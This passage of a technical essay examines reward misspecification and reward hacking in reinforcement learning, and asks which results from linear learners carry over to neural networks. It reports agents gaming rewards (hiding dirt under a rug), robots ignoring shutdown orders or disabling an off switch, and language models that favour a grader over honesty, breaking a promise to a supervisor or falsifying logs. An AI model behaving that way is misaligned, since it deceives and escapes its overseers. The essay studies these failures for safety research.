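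This safety is lost when policies can be random. Suppose the robot cleans each room with probability 0.5, then changes the probabilities to 0.4 for the attic, 0.5 for the bedroom and 0.7 for the kitchen. The return under the written reward, which leaves out the kitchen, falls from 1 to 0.9, while the intended return rises from 1.5 to 1.6. Reversing the change would therefore improve the return under the written reward but reduce the intended return.

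This happens because expected return is linear in visit frequencies:

J(π) = sum over s and a of r(s,a) × (expected discounted visits to s,a under π)

A reward function defines the direction in the space of visit frequencies in which return increases fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. The agent can make that change if the set of policies includes every small variation on some policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for such a set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result also holds for sets limited to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

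The greedy policies of a finite grid form a finite set. Skalse and colleagues show that, for any finite set of policies, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. If they do, two non-constant rewards must either agree completely or disagree completely. Even with this condition, the theorem does not guarantee that the designer's own reward is one of the unhackable partners.

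Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, because it counts any reversed pair, even one that a learner would never encounter. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a different definition, which Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) adopt in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Under it, the written reward must correlate with the intended one on the states and actions of a reference policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the written reward yields a lower intended return than the reference policy. If the reference policy goes around the flower bed, the two rewards agree on everything it visits, yet the optimised robot earns an intended return of 2.10 instead of 3.85.

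A hackable reward doesn't always cause harm in practice. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated random rewards for grids, trees and other small decision processes, and blended each with a second random reward to make imperfect proxies. They optimised the proxies more and more strongly, and in 19.3% of 30,400 cases the true return peaked and then fell. They computed the policies by value iteration, so poor value features did not cause the fall. The percentage depends on how they sampled the problems and does not estimate how often this happens with rewards that people write.

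### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed an agent that does not take the written weights literally. It assumes that the designer chose weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, and asks which intended weights would explain that choice. The probability of the stated weights, given intended weights θ, is

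proportional to exp( β θ·ψ_train )

where ψ_train holds the expected feature totals of the behaviour that the stated weights produce in training, and β measures how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible θ.

If the training grid has no flower bed, the total for the bed is 0 whatever the agent does. Every bed weight explains the stated reward equally well, so the agent's beliefs about that weight stay where they started. Suppose it considers −5, 0 and 5 equally likely:

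| Bed weight | Straight through | Around |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2.10 | 3.85 |
| 0 | 7.10 | 3.85 |
| 5 | 12.10 | 3.85 |
| Average | 7.10 | 3.85 |

An agent that maximises average reward still crosses the bed, so uncertainty alone does not change its behaviour. The agent in the study chooses the path with the best worst-case reward, so it goes around. The same caution would make it avoid a cell worth 5, a drawback the researchers acknowledge.

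They tested the method in Lavaland, a grid where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps contained 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, under four conditions:

- The robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava.
- It had two sensors that agreed in training, but on lava one reported grass and the other reported the target.
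- It had no lava feature, only 50 noisy numbers for each cell, and the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains.
- It had the same 50 numbers, but the designer based the reward on the output of a terrain classifier.

In the last two conditions, the designer's reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot that treated the reward as evidence avoided lava more reliably than the one that took it literally. Results with the raw numbers were similar to those with terrain features. The classifier condition was harder for every method, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target before the robot evaluated the cell.

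Worst-case planning depends on the reference point, meaning the feature totals that score zero. If the designer subtracts one action's features from those of both actions, that action scores 0 under every weight, and the agent picks it unless the other is better under every weight. Of the three reference points the researchers tried, the average feature totals from training worked best. The method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes a good approximation of the intended one. The researchers would not expect any linear reward to fit well if the cells were described by their red, green and blue values.

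The Lavaland method also assumes that the stated reward works well in training. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) drop this assumption in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They ask people to compare the agent's behaviour with a reference policy's, then learn a correction to the reward for individual transitions, favouring lower rewards where the agent behaved worse. In the flower-bed grid, a person could reveal that the reward leaves something out by preferring the longer route, without having to mention the bed. This method requires someone to see and judge the bad behaviour, whereas the Lavaland robot tries to avoid it on first encounter.

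### Missing and superfluous features

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a robot learns reward weights from a person's orders. Each round has 10 actions, each with 10 random features, and an action's value is the weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights but makes mistakes, ordering each action with probability proportional to exp(value/2). The robot finds the weights that best explain the orders so far, then takes the action with the highest value under those weights, even if the person ordered a different one.

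With the right features, this robot eventually earns more than one that always obeys, because it learns to recognise mistaken orders. Milli and colleagues then gave it too few or too many features:

| Robot's features | Obedience, compared with the right features | Reward, compared with always obeying |
|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Lower | Can be worse |
| Some superfluous | Higher | Better, and eventually as good as with the right features |

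The flower bed example shows how a missing feature can mislead such a robot. Suppose the robot's only features are steps and reaching the goal, and the person orders it to go around. Going around adds 1.539 discounted steps and lowers the goal total by 0.171. To treat the order as a good one, the robot must conclude that the person likes extra steps, or dislikes reaching the goal more than nine times as much as taking a step. Either conclusion would be wrong on a map with no flower bed. If the robot instead has a superfluous feature, it can learn a weight near 0 for it, though it needs more orders.

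Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. After a single order, the best-fitting weights should almost always rank the ordered action highest, unless no weights can make that action best. For example, if three actions have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), no weights make the middle action the unique best. A person might still order it because of something the robot cannot observe. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often the weights fitted to each order alone would lead it to choose the ordered action. If the share of matches is well below 1, it keeps obeying. This robot did better than the original when features were missing, and equally well when they were not.

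More recent evidence also suggests that a few unnecessary features do little harm. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) studies an agent that must infer another agent's reward. The method still beat its baseline when the experimenters added features whose true weights were 0. Its average return was −131.8 with two extra features and −130.9 with five.

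Extra features do not protect against every error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot whose reward formula has the wrong sign 10% of the time. In half of those cases, the error makes the robot ignore a shutdown order and cause a loss of 50. This 5% chance reduces the expected reward by 2.5, which is more than the robot's maximum reward of 2. Programming the robot to obey shutdown orders regardless of its estimates raises the expected reward to 0.9, but only if the robot cannot avoid the places where it can receive such orders.

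### Planning for the worst weights

If the designer knows the right features but not their weights, the agent can plan for the worst plausible weights. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested what happens when a feature is also missing. In their pandemic simulation, the written reward put a weight of 10 on infections and smaller weights on two other features. It omitted political cost, which also had a weight of 10 in the true reward.

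One of their methods considered any reward that correlated sufficiently with the written one, and the other considered only weighted sums of the listed features. The linear method had the best worst-case return when the test used those features, but its performance declined when the test used the true reward's features. The more general method's performance hardly changed. The policies were neural networks, but the linear method's weakness came from its list of reward features, because planning for every weighting of those features doesn't protect against a feature missing from the list.

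Correcting one weight can also make another error worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) analyses a linear reward that gives weights a and b to two features that should have none. Each feature has a variance of 1, and their correlation is ρ. If neither is correlated with the feature that matters, optimisation moves the second feature in proportion to ρa + b. Removing the first weight changes this to b. With a = b = 1 and ρ = −0.8, the value rises from 0.2 to 1, because the first error had been offsetting most of the second.

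Small errors in the reward matter most when the agent can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a reward that gives slight credit to a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. The agent can stay in that state and collect the credit indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, a mistaken reward of 0.05 per step adds up to 5. The successor features show how this happens, because the weight of 0.05 multiplies a discounted feature total of 100.

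### When the designer chooses the flaw

A sceptic can object that these experiments assume their conclusion, because the experimenter leaves out a feature and then observes that the agent ignores it. In the flower-bed grid, one can calculate the result before any learning takes place.

An experimenter who chooses the flaw in the reward can identify what caused the robot's behavior, which is hard when the flaw is unknown. A robot might cross the bed because the reward omits it, because the value features don't distinguish it from an ordinary cell, or because training stopped too early. To separate these explanations, the experimenter can restore the missing reward term while keeping everything else the same, or replace the value features with a table.

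*Q-Learning Lab* (2026) shows how easily poor learning can be mistaken for reward hacking. The researchers varied the reward for falling into a pit in a small grid. With a reward of 5, the optimal policy avoids the pit, but the agent went there because it had not learned well enough. The researchers at first mistook this for reward hacking. Going to the pit becomes optimal when the reward exceeds 7.774, and with a reward of 20, the Q-learning agent went there with all ten seeds. The behaviour looked the same in both cases, and the researchers could tell them apart only by comparing it with the exact optimal policy.

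*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a grid where a robot can deliver dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The written reward depends on how many cells look clean, while the true reward counts deliveries. A small neural network trained on the written reward finished with a written score of 23 and no deliveries. After Osei penalised hiding dirt and failing to deliver it, and added demonstrations of proper cleaning, the written score was again 23, but the robot made two of four possible deliveries. In this grid, the increase in the written score always equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events, so the penalty measures exactly how far the written reward departs from the true one.

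The objection applies more strongly to the remedies. Osei knew about the flaw in advance and so could penalise hiding dirt, but a designer who has forgotten something does not know what to penalise. The Lavaland robot had no such hint, but the experimenters still decided how lava would appear in its 50 numbers. They also assumed a simple model of how designers make mistakes, and proposed testing more realistic models with human subjects.

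## Judging whether a result carries over to neural networks

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, and most layers then apply a simple nonlinear function to the sums. In many networks that estimate action values, the last layer is a plain weighted sum:

Q(s,a) = w_a·x(s; v)

Here v stands for all the weights in the earlier layers. The last layer is a linear learner, but training changes v, so the features x change too. Freezing the earlier layers, as Su and colleagues did, makes the network a linear learner with fixed features.

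### When the features change during training

In the two-state example, suppose the network has three weights: u_A and u_B, which are the features of A and B, and w, which multiplies the current state's feature, u. After an error δ, w changes by αδu and u changes by αδw.

If the network starts where the linear learner stopped, with features of 1 and 2 and w = 1/3, the errors are 1 in A and −0.5 in B, and the updates to w still cancel. But u_A rises by α/3 and u_B falls by α/6, so the network keeps learning. With a small step size, the features end up at about 2.06 and 1.03 and w at about 0.65, which gives the true values of 4/3 and 2/3.

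The effect of each update also changes. An error of 1 in A moves the estimate for A by about 1.11α at the start of training and about 4.66α by the end, so a step size that was safe early on may be too large later.

An effect that lasts in a linear learner can be temporary in a network. When an operator interrupted 75% of the visits to B, the linear learner's estimates settled at 1.33 for A and 2.67 for B. If the three-weight network makes the same mixture of updates for the ordinary action, again starting from features of 1 and 2 and w = 1/3, its estimate for B rises to about 1.7 and then falls back to the true value of 0.67. This network has a separate feature weight for each state, which makes it as flexible as a table. A real network shares its early weights among many states and may never fully remove the error.

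### Which results survive

Networks can overcome some representational limits of fixed features. In the lamp problem, a hidden unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both lamps are lit and 0 otherwise, so it can replace the missing product x₁x₂. A network can learn such a unit but isn't guaranteed to.

| Earlier result | Does it hold when the features change? |
|---|---|
| A weighted sum of the two lamp inputs cannot express "exactly one is lit" | No, a hidden unit can supply the missing feature |
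| On-policy temporal-difference learning converges, with a bounded error | Only while the earlier layers are frozen |
| Two situations with identical inputs get identical values | Yes |
| Off-policy bootstrapping can make the weights diverge | Yes, as a possibility |
| Sarsa's target includes forced actions and one-step Q-learning's does not | Yes, but the proofs of convergence do not carry over |
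| Finding one rewarded leaf in a huge tree can take exponentially many episodes | Yes |
| An attribute missing from the reward has no weight in any policy's value | Yes |

The last two results carry over to neural networks because they don't depend on how the learner estimates values. Du and colleagues' lower bound applies to every algorithm, including one that ignores the features it is given and learns its own. The argument about missing reward features concerns the true values under the reward as written, so a better estimator only makes the agent follow that reward more accurately.

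A network with frozen early layers can reproduce any linear example of divergence, so neural networks can diverge too. But such an example does not show how often ordinary training would diverge. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) treats the instability of even simple linear methods as a reason to study how value networks change during training before drawing conclusions about how they generalise.

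Many of the earlier checks still work on a saved copy of a network. The designer can freeze the copy, record the inputs to its last layer, and run the rank test or solve for the projected fixed point. The result applies only to that moment in training, so the designer has to repeat the check on later copies.

### Linear learners against deep networks on Atari

Atari scores from the 2010s show how well fixed features could perform. DQN, the deep Q-network that reached human-level scores on many Atari games, learned its features from screen images. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) asked how much of DQN's success came from general properties of its network's design. They built those properties into fixed features, one at a time, and trained the weights with Sarsa(λ).

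They started with 28,672 features, each marking whether a given colour appears in a given part of the screen. They then added features for relative position, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one, anywhere on the screen. To capture movement, they added features that compare the current screen with the one five frames earlier. Finally, they grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into blobs, a crude form of object detection. The full set had about 115 million features, nearly all of them 0 on any one screen.

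In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the best earlier linear features had scored about −19. With as much training as DQN received, features for relative positions raised the average score to 10.9, movement raised it to 18.9, and blobs raised it to 20.1.

DQN's developers had reported a single training run for each of 49 games, whereas Liang and colleagues ran 24.

| Measure | Result for the linear learner |
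|---|---|
| Average share of runs that beat DQN's run | 41% |
| Games where its middle run beat DQN's run | 21 of 49 |
| Games where its best run beat DQN's run | 32 of 49 |
| Games where its middle run reached 75% of a human's score | 20 of 49 (DQN: 29) |

Liang and colleagues judged their linear learner competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall. DQN had the advantage of being scored with its best set of weights from training, while the linear learner had to use its final weights. The linear learner had the advantage of features designed after the researchers had seen what worked in DQN. The result therefore shows that fixed features could capture much of what the network learned once people knew what to copy. DQN did better in many shooting games and in games such as Breakout that require a view of the whole screen, while the linear learner did better in some games with very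 rare rewards, so the similar overall performance does not show that the two learners fail in similar ways.

The linear learner was also unstable at times. In the driving game Up 'n Down, many runs improved steadily and then collapsed without recovering.

### Linear policies for simulated robots

A linear policy computes each motor command as a weighted sum of sensor readings. In 2017, Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues trained such policies on standard simulated-robot tasks, and the policies performed competitively with neural networks. They also found that the usual tests were narrow. Ordinary training produced policies that were reliable only near their usual path, while policies trained from a wider range of starting states could recover from large pushes.

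In 2018, Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht found good linear policies by randomly changing the weights and moving them towards the changes that earned more reward. Their method matched the best data efficiency reported on the standard walking and running tasks, and it was at least 15 times as computationally efficient as the fastest competing method. Its performance varied widely across hundreds of random seeds.

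These studies concern policies that map readings directly to actions, so they provide little evidence about the value-estimation failures described earlier. But they show that a benchmark can be too easy to reveal what a deep network adds.

The Atari and robot comparisons do not describe the current frontier. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, which uses deep networks, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robotics to follow language models, with large-scale training on demonstrations and then reinforcement learning in simulation. Linear learners are now more useful as baselines for judging how hard a task is.

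Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that hardly anyone cares about the benchmarks themselves, so every paper proposing a reinforcement learning algorithm is implicitly claiming that its improvement will carry over to some other problem, which the paper often doesn't name. Researchers have no agreed way to rank algorithms from benchmark scores, and Vinitsky blames this for the continued use of variants of a method about ten years old. If transfer between deep learning tasks is this uncertain, a claim that results from a linear learner carry over to neural networks needs its own evidence.

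### The Two-Room experiment

When features change, new learning can overwrite old learning, which researchers call interference. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* with two unconnected rooms, each a 20 × 20 grid. In the first room, the agent should go from the top left to the bottom right as fast as possible. In the second, it should go the opposite way. The agent observes its position and the room number, so it always has enough information to tell the rooms apart.

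A third of the way through training, the experimenters moved the agent from the first room to the second, but kept measuring how well it would do in the first. DQN's performance in the first room collapsed as it learned the second. A linear Q-learner with tile coding kept its performance because, under its tiling, the two rooms shared no features.

The linear learner didn't forget because the rooms had separate features. When rooms share a feature, a linear learner can forget too. Suppose each room has one state, with a correct value of 1 in the first and −1 in the second, and the features are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Weights of (1, −2) would fit both values exactly. After training in the first room, the weights are (1, 0). When the agent moves to the second room, its estimate of 1 is too high by 2. One update with a step size of 0.5 changes the weights to (0, −1), which corrects the estimate for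 the second room but lowers the estimate for the first from 1 to 0.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to measure interference in networks. They calculate how much an update changes the squared temporal-difference error, averaged over states and actions sampled from past experience, and count the average as interference only if it is positive. Because a few bad periods can ruin a run, their overall score averages only the worst tenth of training periods. The score correlated with unstable performance across a variety of networks, and algorithms designed to reduce it were more stable on several classic control tasks.

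An average can hide the kind of forgetting seen in the Two-Room experiment. In the one-state example, the squared error rises from 0 to 1 in the first room and falls from 4 to 0 in the second. If half the sample comes from each room, the average change is −1.5 and the score is 0. The score is positive only if more than 80% of the sample comes from the first room. An experimenter who cares about how an agent behaves in a particular situation, such as when it receives a stop order, should measure errors in that situation separately.

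Forgetting is still an open problem for neural networks. Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard reinforcement learning textbook with Barto, has called it "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. His proposed cure, which he is developing at a new company, changes how networks learn.

### Testing large models for reward-seeking

Some safety questions concern knowledge that a small learner cannot have. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards, where a grader is whatever scores the model's answers, such as another model or an automatic test. The cart-pole learner has no feature that represents a grader, so it cannot be reward-seeking in this sense. Like every Q-learner, it does pursue reward in the sense that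 its updates favour actions with higher returns.

The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards a certain coding style while the developer prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The difference in how often the copies used the style is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the developer prefers it

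If a model uses the style 70% of the time in both cases, the gap is 0, even though the rate is high. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A single copy could not show this, because the documents might only have made the style more familiar.

The team applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap tended to be larger in later versions. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small.

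They then tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion. The early version's behaviour depended on this much less. A second test, about falsifying logs, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose tendencies were known. Training one open model to exploit its grader raised its average gap on one coding style from 33 to 86 points. They also trained three models to please the user, the grader or the developer. On short programming tasks, each model's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. Since even the unmodified open model had a gap of 33 points, the measure is more useful for comparing models than for judging one alone.

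The o3 results come from one training run. Schoen, a co-author, later noted that these models were almost certainly not trained with multiple agents, whereas newer models presumably are. So even results from direct tests on a large model may not carry over to its successors.

### From a small equation to a large model

Small mathematical models can also make predictions that researchers then test on large networks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics. During reinforcement learning, the model produces groups of answers, and training strengthens those that score above their group's average. If a behaviour appears in a share π of answers, its log-weight grows in each batch by

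k × π × (its average advantage)

where k is a constant that depends on the training method. Suppose answers with the behaviour score g standard deviations higher than the others. Because advantages average zero within each group, the behaviour's average advantage is g(1 − π), and its growth is kgπ(1 − π). At a share of 50%, it grows about 25 times as fast as at 1%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates a similar pattern, in which behaviours that are already common gain the most.

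The Beam developers compared predicted and actual reward gains across 318 training runs. They found that a behaviour's starting share and its advantage under the reward together predicted changes better than the starting share alone. The equation behind these predictions doesn't include the network's features, but using it requires measurements from the actual model before reinforcement learning begins.

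*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a more general framework that breaks the change in a trait's frequency into separate training pressures, so that researchers can measure which ones make the trait more common. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking.

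Simple counting suggests why. Suppose 1,000 updates are divided equally among 100 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced by 10 updates, while a strategy that works in every environment can be reinforced by all 1,000. A linear learner has the same asymmetry, because the weight of a feature that is 1 in every environment can change at every update. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reward-seeking comes to dominate, even if it starts out very rare, if the environments are varied enough. One reader of the paper objected that arithmetic also works across environments and is not reward-seeking. The counting argument applies to all general strategies, so only tests on real models can show which of them will spread.

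### What small testbeds are good for

Small testbeds can reveal causes that would be hard to isolate in a large model. In Young and Sutton's examples, the values were exact for every state the policy visited, so neither noise nor too little training could explain the bad policy. A single counterexample can also refute a general claim. For example, a linear Q-learner's estimates changed when an operator interrupted it in B, which shows that interruptions can affect off-policy learners.

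The case for small models is stronger because theory about large ones is incomplete. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes in its research agenda that researchers see sudden jumps in ability during training but have no concise theory that predicts them from individual updates.

Critics reply that many present concerns depend on knowledge and abilities that small learners lack. Leike and colleagues' agent disabled its off switch because interruptions lowered its measured returns. A language model may already know what an off switch is, who controls it and what developers hope to see in a test, so its behaviour could have causes that are absent from the grid. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, found that even fairly simple networks with memory learned to remember several food patches and to plan implicitly. Reward scores alone did not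 reveal this, and the researchers needed methods from neuroscience to detect it. A linear learner with fixed features, by contrast, remembers only what its designer puts into the features.

The critics' point weakens reassuring results more than worrying ones. A small learner may behave well because it lacks the knowledge needed to behave badly. When one fails, the same mechanism may be present in a larger system, and researchers can look for it there.

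A coin-collecting agent that Højmark and colleagues mention shows how both views can be right. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. A linear learner can reproduce this ambiguity if one feature marks the coin and another marks the right-hand end, because the two are always equal in training. Starting from zero, the learner gives each feature half the total weight, so it scores them equally when the coin and the end are in different places. The example proves that the training data cannot distinguish the two goals. It does not predict which goal a neural network will learn, because that depends on which features the network learns first.

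### Questions for a claimed transfer

Consider the claim that interruptions can change a network's policy by changing which states it updates. The evidence so far comes from linear learners. These questions would help to decide how much weight it deserves:

- Which system is the claim about? "Neural networks" is too broad. A DQN agent that learns from stored experience and a language model trained on groups of answers respond to data in different ways.
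- Does the argument need fixed features? Here it does, because the error lasted in the linear learner but the three-weight network eventually removed it.
- Is the claim that something can happen, or that it usually does? The linear examples establish only the first.
- Does the behaviour require knowledge that the small learner lacks? A change in sampling does not, but a plan to avoid the operator would.
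- Does the effect survive as the learner becomes more like the target? An experimenter can run the same interruptions on fixed features, on a network with frozen early layers and on a network that trains fully. If the effect disappears only in the last case, changing features probably removed it.
- What result would count against the claim? As with the cart-pole experiment, the experimenter should settle this in advance. A temporary shift would still support the claim if someone might deploy the agent before it fades.
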